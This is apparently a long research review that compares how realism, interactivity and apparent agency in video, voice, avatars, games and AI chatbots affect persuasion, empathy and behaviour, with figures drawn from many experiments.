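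*Predicting Empathy and Other Mental States During VR Sessions* (2025) interprets the evidence more favourably, stating that studies have consistently found that immersive 360° scenes produce more empathy than flat video. Some of the support it lists comes from measuring empathy before and after a session, which can show that virtual reality changes empathy but not that it does so more than a film. *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy* describes the results of earlier reviews as mixed. On balance, pictures seem to produce more empathy than text, and watching a film in a headset seems to add little or nothing reliable compared with watching it on a flat screen.

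*Building long-term empathy*, a 2018 study by Herrera and colleagues, compared several ways of getting people to imagine becoming homeless. All of them increased self-reported empathy, however immersive they were, but people who used virtual reality signed a petition in support of homeless people significantly more often than those who only imagined the experience or did a less immersive version of the task. Their attitudes towards homeless people were also more positive over eight weeks.

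*Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy* reports that people who saw a charity appeal in virtual reality intended to donate more than people who saw it on a tablet. This could be an effect of realism, but interactivity is at least as good a candidate. People who saw the appeal in virtual reality also rated it as more vivid, more interactive and better at making them feel that somebody was with them, so the effects of these qualities are hard to separate. The experiments with 360° films come closer to isolating realism, and they mostly show the smallest differences.

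There is little good evidence about real donations. The United Nations credited *Clouds over Sidra*, a virtual reality film about a 12-year-old Syrian refugee, with helping to bring in donations at twice the normal rate. *Virtual reality as a tool for environmental conservation and fundraising* points out that there was no control group and that news coverage of the war may have made people more generous that year. The paper also discusses a Facebook report that 48% of people who viewed charity content in virtual reality were likely to donate, but that figure describes hypothetical gifts.

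### Attention and reach

Nearly all these experiments paid people to look at what the researchers gave them. Outside a survey, a video may have more influence simply because people stop scrolling to watch it. Wittenberg and colleagues accept this objection. Ben Tappin told MIT News that a small advantage per person could quickly add up on video platforms such as TikTok.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In the political advertisements above, video had an effect of 0.15 and the transcript 0.07, so with equal audiences video would have about twice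 the total influence. If video also reached ten times as many people, it would have about 21 times the influence, mostly because of its reach.

The evidence that realism attracts a larger audience is mixed. Wittenberg found in five years of Facebook data that political videos tended to attract more interest and attention than text-based news articles. But videos and articles on Facebook differ in subject, style and publisher, and the platform's ranking affects who sees them. When Wittenberg let people choose what to watch, read and share in a controlled experiment, they had no consistent preference for video. Better evidence may be slow to come because, as Ciccarone (2025) observes, research on partisan media has mostly analysed text and assumed that audiences pay full attention.

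The objection is therefore a good reason not to dismiss video, but it only weakly supports the idea that a medium's influence comes from looking real. It also applies to chatbots, since even a persuasive one changes few minds if few people open it.

### Evidence, impersonation and fraud

Realism matters most when the question is whether something really happened. A recording of a politician taking a bribe is damaging because it is evidence, and it is harder to deny than a vivid description of the same bribe. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, found that politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. These denials were less believable against video than against written reports.

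Video may be losing this advantage as people learn how easy it is to fake. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports that politicians may succeed in discrediting genuine footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, some participants saw a real recording with a false warning that it was a deepfake. Of these, 66% judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who saw the same recording without a warning.

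Impersonation also depends on realism. In January 2024, as WashU recounts, 20,000 New Hampshire residents received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to skip the state's primary. The caller didn't need a good argument, because the instruction seemed to come from the president. Fraud can work the same way. An employee who already follows the finance director's instructions can send money to a thief without any change in attitude, as long as they believe the director is calling. The small effects of video on political opinions are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in a scam.

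The experts in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* made similar distinctions when they rated threats on a seven-point scale. They rated video highest in politics (6.31), text highest in health (5.80) and audio highest in finance (5.65), although audio's lead was too small to be certain. These ratings are opinions about danger and don't measure how many people lose money. A cloned voice that can answer the victim's questions would combine realism with interactivity and apparent agency, a combination that none of the experiments above tested.

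## Experiments that give a chatbot a voice, a face or a body

Unlike the messages in the last section, chatbots can respond to people. Experiments that compare a text chatbot with one that has a voice or a face therefore keep interactivity roughly constant while varying realism. They often vary apparent agency too, because a voice can change people's impression of the mind behind it. This makes it harder to tell what realism alone adds to a conversation.

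### Spoken and typed assistants

*Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used a virtual assistant that promoted a brand. Some typed to the assistant, and others spoke to it with or without a written record of the conversation on screen. Participants found the text assistant more human-like than either voice version, although the researchers had expected voice to make the assistant seem more human and so leave people less alert to persuasion. People who found the assistant more human-like thought better of the brand and were more inclined to buy. Voice also demanded more mental effort, which seemed to make people more aware of the attempt to persuade them.

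Overall, text was no more persuasive than voice. According to *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a doctoral thesis that discusses the experiment, people's attitudes to the brand and their willingness to consider buying it were about the same with both. Text users remembered more of the branded content. The supposed persuasive advantage of text depends on ratings of human-likeness, which the researchers measured but did not control. People who liked the brand may have rated everything about the assistant more generously.

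Ischen suggests that a voice can make it more obvious that the speaker is a machine. If so, better synthetic speech might reverse the result. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) tested this with 212 people, who interacted with an agent that recommended a camera using text, a standard synthetic voice or a voice with improved prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech). The improved voice adjusted its prosody to what the user already knew, much as people stress information that is new to their listener. It gave people a better attitude to the brand than text did, apparently because the agent seemed more human-like and personal. Both experiments could be right if synthetic speech helps only once it reaches a certain quality.

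But the improved voice stressed words depending on what the user knew, which is a small way of responding to that user and suggests a speaker who is keeping track of the listener. The change may therefore have increased interactivity and apparent agency as well as realism.

Other features of a voice can also matter. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. Statements worked better than questions, and gentle or stern tones worked better than coquettish ones. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference. The best voice depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product and whether the call came at a weekend. The experiments compared voices with one another, not with text.

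### What a voice conveys about a mind

In *The Humanizing Voice* (2017), the psychologists Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley studied how people judge those who disagree with them on divisive issues. Participants thought an opponent had a more capable mind after hearing them explain a view than after reading the same content. The researchers traced this partly to vocal cues such as intonation.

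The year before, Schroeder and Epley had reported that people were more likely to think a human had written a script if they heard someone speak it than if they read it, even when a computer had written it. Like the voice, a subtitled silent video of a person performing the script added realism, but it did not have this effect. Speech without natural variation in pace and intonation did not have it either.

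This makes comparisons of voice and text hard to interpret. A good voice may increase both realism and perceived mind, and either could explain a gain in persuasion. A poor voice may increase realism but reduce perceived mind, which is one interpretation of the experiment with 450 people. In that case, finding no overall difference could mean that neither variable matters or that their effects cancelled out. Flattening the intonation of a good voice doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes the speech less realistic. Labelling the same speaker as a human or an AI changes apparent agency more directly.

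A voice also changes the conversation. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but they covered a wider range of ideas. In a four-week trial of chatbot use, people disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Users of two versions of a chatbot may therefore say different things to it and hear different arguments in return, even if both versions run on the same model.

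### Adding a face

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) reviewed 46 studies of on-screen faces and statistically combined the results of 25. It found that adding a face had a larger effect than animating it more realistically.

That pattern suggests that the presence of a character matters more than how lifelike it is, which fits the rival hypothesis fairly well. However, adding a character and making it more lifelike are changes of different sizes, and animation before 2007 was crude by today's standards. Yee and colleagues call the effects quite small, with a face explaining about 2.5% of the variance in results. In a comparison of two equal groups, that corresponds to a standardised effect size of about 0.32. This is several times the advantage of video over a transcript on political agreement, but the outcomes here include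 opinions of the interface itself, so a face isn't necessarily several times as persuasive.

More recently, *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and a photorealistic face in one experiment with 92 Americans aged 18 to 40. Three of the four groups talked with an AI version of themselves, 30 years older. Participants described their lives and hopes, which the system used to invent memories for the older self. One group typed to the older self beside an aged portrait of their own face. Another saw the portrait and heard the older self speak in a clone of their own voice. A third saw the portrait move and speak. The control group talked to an assistant with a neutral voice and face. The same language model, Claude 4, wrote the replies in all four groups.

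The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves. Compared with the control group, this rose by 0.60 points with text, 0.76 with voice and 0.74 with the moving face. The differences between these three were too small to distinguish from chance. The moving face had the largest effect on how vividly people imagined their future selves (1.08, against 0.86 for text), but that difference could also have been due to chance.

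Participants rated how realistic the interaction was at 5.71 for text, 5.55 for voice and 5.41 for the moving face. Text had the least sensory detail but seemed at least as real as the others, presumably because people were judging whether the older self was believable as a person. Such realism ratings may therefore reflect something closer to perceived mind.

The evidence does not fully support Albrecht and colleagues' conclusion that how compelling an interaction feels matters far more than its form. With 23 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the moving face. The text version also included a realistic portrait. The link between a compelling conversation and a larger effect is a correlation, so people who were already open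 to the exercise may have scored higher on both. Topics also differed between the groups. Messages about careers and business made up 52.6% of the text conversations, while the voice and moving-face groups talked more about life and the future.

Nobody in the experiment had to do anything afterwards. But Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier work in which bank customers who saw an aged image of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account, so pictures may affect behaviour even without a conversation.

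### Environmental choices after talking to an avatar

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a later study by two of the Future You researchers, found a clear difference between a text chatbot and a talking avatar. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of 94 to 100 people. Four groups each spoke with a different animated avatar, which resembled a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The avatars and the chatbot had access to the same facts about packaging and recycling, and the conversations lasted at least five minutes.

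Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging, in each of four categories (fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap). They also answered questions about their attitudes to the environment. The table shows each group's difference from the group that had no conversation, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics.

| Group | Low-packaging choices, immediately (out of 4) | Environmental attitudes, immediately (1–7) | Low-packaging choices, two months later (out of 4) |
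|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.36 | +0.66 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61 | +0.22 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48 | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

All four avatars had a reliable immediate effect on choices, while the text chatbot had none. The fairest comparison is between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because they had similar instructions and neither had a famous identity. The avatar led by 0.40 choices (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra low-packaging choice in every ten.

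This is the best evidence in this section that a voice and a face can affect something close to behaviour. It also reverses the pattern found by Yee and colleagues, since the same avatar had no clear advantage over text on attitudes. But the product choices were simulated. Participants could also pledge part of a bonus payment to a climate cause or say how willing they were to share climate information, and none of the five chatbots made a detectable difference to either.

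Realism in the ordinary sense probably doesn't explain the gain. The researchers made the avatars look animated, partly to avoid making people uneasy, and a talking whale has no real counterpart. The four avatars also had similar effects on choices. Perhaps people felt that somebody was there and would have felt awkward ignoring the advice straight afterwards.

That explanation is only a guess, because the avatar also had a face and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing. The language differed somewhat too. By the researchers' automated count, the text chatbot prompted people to reflect in 84% of the passages analysed and the unnamed woman in 72%. The text conversation had no effect, which is surprising given how much AI chats increased petition signing in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the result may be due more to a weak text chatbot than to an especially persuasive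 avatar.

About two months later, 287 people returned. Only the whale group still made reliably more low-packaging choices than the group with no conversation, and no group had reliably better attitudes. Some participants had talked to their assigned chatbot again by then, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. The whale's advantage over the average of the other avatars was also uncertain (0.33, interval −0.01 to 0.66). If that advantage is real, it may come from the whale's story, because the whale described damage to its own home, while the other avatars mostly didn't speak as victims.

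### Eeriness and trust

The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that an almost human face or voice can put people off. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust. Many reported that eeriness reduced trust, but others found no significant effect. Some did not produce an uncanny valley, so they could not test its consequences.

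Showing that people find a figure creepy is not enough to demonstrate an uncanny valley, since a corpse may disturb people simply because it is dead. Alipour and colleagues therefore discuss stricter criteria, which require researchers to show at least three to five levels of human-likeness, have people rate those levels independently, and find that reactions become less favourable just before the fully human end. Most of the studies in the review used still pictures or imaginary situations and asked people how much they trusted the figure. Their answers may not predict whether they would follow its advice in a live conversation.

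Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Kulms and Kopp found that people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human. But the agent's appearance did not affect whether people used its advice on a task, while the quality of the advice did. The uncanny valley therefore gives some reason to expect people to like an imperfect avatar less, but much less reason to expect it to influence them less.

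### Live voice and political opinions

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then had a live spoken conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

The researchers assigned the model a position but did not instruct it to persuade anyone. When the position was that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction. When it was that feminism had gone too far, they moved 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model's replies included new evidence in 98% of conversations with the first position and 88% with the second, where the model changed the subject more often.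 The voice technology was the same throughout, so the content of the replies may explain part of the difference.

In conversations where the model was more flattering and agreeable, people felt it was more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that asking people how persuasive a conversation was, as studies such as Future You did, may not show how much it changed their opinions.

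Frantzi and colleagues had no text group, and they describe evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested both voice and text with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, on debating topics such as whether social media make people stupid. Both changed people's beliefs more than a control conversation did. But only 32 people used text and 24 used voice, far too few to show which was more persuasive. The voice group could also read a transcript as they talked.

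No 2026 experiment appears to have compared the effects of live voice and text on political attitudes in a sample large enough to detect a modest difference, and none appears to have tested the effect of live video on those attitudes. Apart from the bonus pledges in the avatar experiment, none appears to have tested the effect of live voice or video on real donations. The large trials in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used text, partly because political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle.

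## Experiments that compare playing, watching and reading

Researchers can test interactivity directly by having one person play a game while another watches a recording of it. Both see and hear the same things, so realism stays the same. Apparent agency changes less than it does between a chatbot and an essay, although players may see a character they control as an extension of themselves rather than as somebody else. Researchers can also test realism by turning a game's story into text. Most of these comparisons have used persuasive games, which are designed to make players care about people such as refugees, or violent games, which critics fear make players aggressive.

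### A refugee's story, played, watched or read

In the online game *Darfur is Dying*, the player is a refugee who fetches water for a camp while avoiding militia patrols. *The effects of a serious game on role-taking and willingness to help* (Peng, Lee and Heeter, 2010) found that people who played it were more willing to help victims of the war in Darfur than people who watched a recording or read a text about the same events. Players also identified more with the refugee, which seemed to explain some of the difference. Watching had no clear advantage over reading.

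The rival hypothesis predicts this result for interactivity, but Peng and colleagues did not test an interactive text, so the benefit might have required both choices and animation. They also measured only what people said they would do.

Steinemann, Mekler and Opwis, in *Increasing Donating Behavior Through a Game for Change* (2015), addressed both problems. Their 234 participants followed a girl called Poni through one of six versions of the story. It came as text, text with screenshots or animation, and each format had a version with choices and one without. In the interactive texts, readers clicked on the direction in which Poni should run. Afterwards everyone received an unexpected $1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to the charity Save Darfur. The average percentages donated were:

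| | Text | Text with pictures | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choices | 49 | 53 | 51 |
| Choices | 65 | 55 | 67 |

Overall, people who made choices gave 63% and the others gave 51%, a difference of 12 points with a margin of error of about 10. The format made no detectable difference. Interactivity didn't increase people's stated willingness to help, so attitudes and behaviour diverged here too.

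Even so, the results don't clearly show that interactivity matters more than realism. As in the invented experiment on saving a wood, the direct test is to compare interactive text with non-interactive video. Interactive text led by 14 points (65 − 51), but with about 40 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 17 points. The difference in realism between text and video was also small, because the game has simple, cartoon-like animation.

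Readers' choices also had little effect on the plot of the interactive texts. Sending Poni towards the militia's jeep ended the story at once, but whatever else readers chose, the plot was the same and the militia caught her on the eighth page. Readers didn't know this, so if the choices did increase donations, the cause was probably their sense of agency rather than their actual influence on the story.

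### Choices that may not matter

*Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change* (Steinemann, Iten and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment that found no such effect. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and tested 634 people. Everyone read a story about a single parent of three who becomes homeless. As they read, 331 participants made eight decisions, such as whether to open a letter immediately or wait until the evening, while the other 303 made none.

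The researchers used a yoked design, in which each person who could not choose read a version produced by someone else's choices. Differences in content therefore cannot explain the result. In an ordinary comparison, people who choose might also see different scenes or learn different facts.

People who made choices and people who didn't both gave about 30% of a $1 reward to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. The estimated effect of making choices was one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points, so an effect as large as the earlier 12 points is unlikely in this case. People who made choices felt more responsible for what happened, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they didn't identify more with the parent or find the story more meaningful.

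Steinemann, Iten and colleagues suggest that the choices in their story may have been too trivial to increase donations. Every version ended with a friend offering the family a home, whereas a wrong turn in the Darfur game can lead to capture. But the choices in the Darfur text had almost as little effect on the plot, so this explanation works only if what matters is how much seems to be at stake. They also suggest that interactivity may not increase donations, and that the earlier, smaller experiments overestimated its effect. Their experiment was much larger and controlled the content better, so it deserves more weight, at least for stories with undramatic choices.

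High-stakes decisions don't guarantee an effect, either. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game* (van ’t Riet, Meeuwes and colleagues, 2018) used *Against All Odds*, a game in which the player flees an unnamed country. The player must decide whether to sign a declaration of support for the regime and whether to leave an injured friend on a mountain path, and some decisions lead to prison or death.

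In the first experiment, 131 students played the game, watched part of a television programme about refugees, read a newspaper interview with two refugees or did none of these. In the second, 94 students played the game, read a description of the same events or did neither. On a seven-point scale, willingness to help averaged 5.13 after the game and 4.94 in the control group in the first experiment. In the second, it averaged 5.28 after the game and 5.53 in the control group. No two groups differed substantially in either experiment.

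The third experiment isolated interactivity better because 161 secondary school pupils either played the game or watched an edited recording of it. Players felt more strongly that they were inside the character's body, but again they weren't substantially more willing to help. The experiments could have missed a modest effect, and the students in the first two were already sympathetic. Still, the game did no better than the texts, even though it took about 15 minutes and they took only two and a half.

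### Identification, distraction and blame

A story may be more persuasive when people can make choices in it. Players can choose actions they agree with, which may lead them to share the character's goals and feelings. They may also feel responsible for what happens to the character. If a refugee takes a wrong turn, for example, a reader may pity her, but a player who chose that turn may also feel at fault.

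Evidence that playing makes people feel closer to a character is clearer than evidence that this closeness changes their views of real people. *Video games for good* (Li and van Berlo, 2025) compared 93 people who played a scene of domestic violence from *Detroit: Become Human* with 73 who sat beside a player and watched. Players felt more as if they were the character, by about half a standard deviation, but had no more empathy for victims of gendered violence than the watchers did.

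Participants who felt more like the character rated their understanding of victims' feelings higher. Li and van Berlo conclude that playing increases empathy by increasing this sense of embodiment. But their study didn't control how embodied people felt, and more empathetic people may come to feel like the character more easily. Even if embodiment helps, something else about playing may cancel the benefit.

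The researchers' best evidence for an effect of playing comes from a timed word-sorting test of how readily people associate victims with weakness. This association fell more among players than among watchers. However, the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and assignment wasn't fully random because participants who arrived without a partner always became players.

Having to make choices could cancel the benefits of choice, for example by distracting the player. A player who is trying not to run out of money may pay little attention to why the money is short. In the second experiment by van ’t Riet and colleagues, the game scored 4.00 out of 7 for immersion, defined as motivation to keep going, while the text scored 5.51. This fits the idea that having to choose can interrupt absorption in a story.

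Choice could also encourage players to blame the victim. Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, tested this with *Spent*, a game that an advertising agency designed to create sympathy for poor people. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who must get through a month. If the car breaks down, paying for repairs may leave too little for the rent, while a player who takes the bus may be late for work and lose the job. The game shows that every option can be bad, but because each setback follows a decision, a player may conclude that people become poor by making bad decisions.

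The first experiment had 227 participants. Some played *Spent*, some watched a recording of someone else playing it, and a control group played a game about preparing for natural disasters. The table gives the averages, adjusted for age, gender, income and political views.

| | Control game | Played *Spent* | Watched *Spent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards poor people (1–50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
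| Support for anti-poverty policies (1–6) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Belief that people control their own poverty (1–6) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Compared with the control game, watching had a reliable effect on all three measures, while playing had no reliable effect on any of them. Playing had no advantage over watching, but this doesn't show that watching was better, because Roussos and Dovidio compared each group's attitudes with those of the control group, and the players and watchers were only about two points apart on warmth.

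The results also give little support to the idea that playing leads to blame. Players felt more control over events in the game than watchers did, but they were no more likely than the control group to think that people control their own poverty. Players who made it to the end of the month might have concluded that anyone could do so, yet they tended to feel slightly more sympathy. Distraction isn't an obvious explanation either, because all three groups felt equally alert and interested. (Alert players can still concentrate on the wrong thing.)

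The evidence for blame comes from the second experiment, which had 47 students. Among those who least believed that society rewards merit, playing *Spent* led to more blame and colder attitudes than playing a recycling game did. Students with stronger beliefs in merit didn't change reliably. The finding comes from only part of a very small sample. Nobody watched *Spent*, so the experiment can't show that making the choices caused the effect.

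Some persuasive games have worked well. Steinemann and colleagues report Ruggiero's finding that *Spent* improved attitudes towards homeless people more than an article did. In Hungary, an online game that asked players to take the perspective of others reduced prejudice against Roma people, and the effect lasted at least a month. According to *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, the reduction was equivalent to half the difference in prejudice between voters for the far-right and centre-right parties. But the control group played an unrelated game, so a film with the same content might have done as well.

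### Violent games

Violent games usually carry no explicit message, so people worry that they influence players through practice and reward rather than ordinary persuasion. Players practise violence and are rewarded for it, whereas people who watch a film only see it. If practice and reward do have this influence, playing should have more effect than watching.

In 2008 Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken had 57 children aged 10 to 13 either play a violent game, watch the same game or play a non-violent one. After a free play session at school, the researchers asked the children which of their classmates had behaved aggressively. Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had watched it, but girls showed no difference. This is unusually good evidence in one respect, because it concerns real behaviour among children who knew each other. But each group had only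 about ten boys and ten girls.

Lin (2013) compared playing a violent game with watching a recording of it and watching a similar scene from the film it was based on. According to Steinemann and colleagues, playing produced more aggressive feelings and thoughts in the short term. However, van ’t Riet and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Sherry, who concluded that games had a smaller effect on aggression than television violence did. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Devilly and colleagues, who found no difference between the effects of a violent book, television programme and game. Overall, there is no consistent evidence that interactivity makes violent media more harmful.

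David Zendle and colleagues at the University of York instead varied the realism of violent games. To measure how readily aggressive ideas came to mind, they asked players to complete word fragments such as "explo_e", which could become "explore" or "explode". In a 2015 experiment, more detailed graphics led to fewer aggressive completions.

In 2018 they reported experiments on behavioural realism, meaning how closely characters move and act like real people. One comparison varied whether bodies fell and crumpled in a lifelike way, and another varied whether computer-controlled soldiers used realistic tactics. Neither change had a detectable effect on players' word completions. Soldiers with believable tactics may also seem to have intentions, so the second change probably increased apparent agency along with realism. These experiments count against the idea that realism brings violence to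 mind, but word completions don't measure aggressive behaviour.

A much larger dispute is about whether violent games have any meaningful effect at all. In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues combined the experiments they considered best designed and found a correlation of 0.21 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Christopher Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis, mainly of studies of children and adolescents, found a correlation of 0.06, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

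Part of the disagreement is about publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results over others. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed Anderson's data and found signs of substantial bias in the experiments. After correcting for it, they judged the effect on aggressive behaviour to be very small. Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied the same year that a smaller but still worrying effect remained. Both sides relied on statistical guesses about the missing results.

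Estimates have moved closer together in studies that follow young people over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) found that violent gaming predicted later physical aggression with a standardised coefficient of about 0.08, after allowing for earlier aggression and other characteristics. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) estimated the correlation at 0.06. The first team treated the result as support for a real effect, while the second considered it too small to matter in practice. A parent could predict almost nothing about one child from an effect of this size. It could still matter across millions of players if violent games cause the aggression. These studies can't establish that, because children who are becoming more aggressive may also choose more violent games.

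We would learn little about interactivity even from a firm answer, because most of the experiments in these meta-analyses compare playing a violent game with playing a non-violent one. They test the effect of violent content. Far fewer experiments test interactivity by comparing playing with watching.

### The same facts in an essay, a chatbot and a game

"Interactive" covers both choosing actions in a game and talking with a chatbot. Alavi and colleagues compared the two in an experiment that presented the same five arguments and facts about either recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot or a game. One of the facts was that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make new metal.

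The analysis covered 43 people, most of them aged 18 to 34. Fourteen read an AI-written essay, 14 chatted with an AI about the topic, and 15 played a text-based game. In one version of the game, the player is Alex, who has six days to win support for public transport before a vote in a polluted city. Players could pick from a list of actions or type their own, and the facts came up in documents and conversations as the story went on.

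| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Said they believed more strongly that acting would help | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Said they were more inclined to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Rating of how much they had learned (1–5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Quiz score a day later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

The chatbot had a statistically reliable advantage over both the essay and the game on importance. About 11 people in the chatbot group reported an increase, compared with 4 in the essay group. Participants judged for themselves whether they had changed, and their answers may reflect how much they enjoyed the conversation. The groups did not differ reliably in belief or intention. Many participants already recycled or used public transport regularly, which left little room for them to do more.

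Players thought they had learned less than readers did, yet scored about half a point higher on the quiz the next day. Alavi and colleagues suggest that having to respond made people process the facts more deeply, even if an essay felt more like a lesson. But the differences in quiz scores weren't statistically reliable, so they could be due to chance. They could also be due to repetition. The game used about 1,890 words on average to convey the five facts, compared with about 530 from the chatbot, and in the researchers' example it gives the same figure for transport emissions several times within a few turns.

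The game and the chatbot were both interactive, but the game seemed less persuasive, perhaps partly because it was less believable. Seven people in the game group raised doubts about realism, compared with four in the chatbot group and none in the essay group. Some players thought their choices worked out too smoothly, which was a problem with the plot that better pictures wouldn't have fixed.

The two formats also involved different kinds of interaction. Players took about 14 turns and chatbot users about seven, but players mostly picked from the list, so they typed 41 words in total, compared with 151 in the chats. The chats were more conversational, more personal and more obviously an attempt to persuade. For example, the chatbot asked people what they would buy with the money they saved by not driving. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment can't show which of these differences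 made the topic seem more important.

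## Experiments that compare talking with an AI and reading its arguments

Several experiments larger than the one by Alavi and colleagues have compared chatting with an AI about politics or health with reading a text on the same subject. Both formats are plain text, so realism hardly varies, and the comparison tests interactivity more directly than one involving a voice or a face. Apparent agency may still differ, because a program that answers questions can seem more like a person than a paragraph does. The results conflict, partly because the length of the reading material varied greatly between experiments.

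### A clear advantage for conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest comparison. People in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after an AI tried to persuade them. Some talked with the AI, while others read a 200-word message it had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

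If the conversation's extra 2.94 points are 41% of the message's effect, the message moved opinions by 2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 points and the conversation by 7.2 + 2.94 = 10.1. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation. A message that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

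Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven. They evidently found the conversations engaging, at least in a paid survey. The researchers say that their results "conclusively demonstrate" that conversation has a larger immediate effect than a static message. That claim is fair for a 200-word message. But a nine-minute conversation has room for many more arguments, so the result doesn't show that people changed their views more because the AI was responding to them.

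### Trials that found no clear advantage

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) kept the arguments more alike. They had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 Americans) or on teachers bringing their politics into the classroom (1,819). Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

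Both kinds of message and the direct argument had similar effects. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no reliable effect on views about immigration, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest effect and the generic message the smallest. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. To check which arguments people had received, the researchers had an AI summarise the main argument from each exchange in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across the formats, so people received much the same argument whether they read a message or talked with the AI.

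The paper gives two figures, 2 points and about 1.5 points, for the smallest difference between formats that the experiment could reliably detect. It would probably have detected a 3-point advantage for conversation, as in the UK. But conversation might multiply the effect of an argument instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If a message moves people by 3 points and conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive, the advantage is 1.2 to 1.6 points, which this experiment could easily have missed. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

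Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested three ways of moving Americans' views on immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group of 287 people chatted with GPT-4o, another of 283 chatted with a person who would earn a $1 bonus for succeeding, and the remaining 277 read a list of arguments that the AI and the human persuaders also had.

The final answers did not differ reliably between any two groups. People who read the list shifted most between their first and second answers, and in one analysis both chat groups finished about 0.13 scale points further from the middle than the readers did, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Some of each shift may have happened anyway, because people who start with extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time, and there was no untreated group to measure this. This affects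 all three groups alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

Participants enjoyed the AI chat most and felt that it addressed their individual concerns best. But neither rating reliably predicted how much their views changed once Walter controlled for how much they had learned, how much they trusted the source and whether they had reinterpreted what they already knew. This counts somewhat against the idea that chatbots persuade by answering each person's particular doubts. The evidence is only correlational, though, and people may be poor judges of which reply changed their mind.

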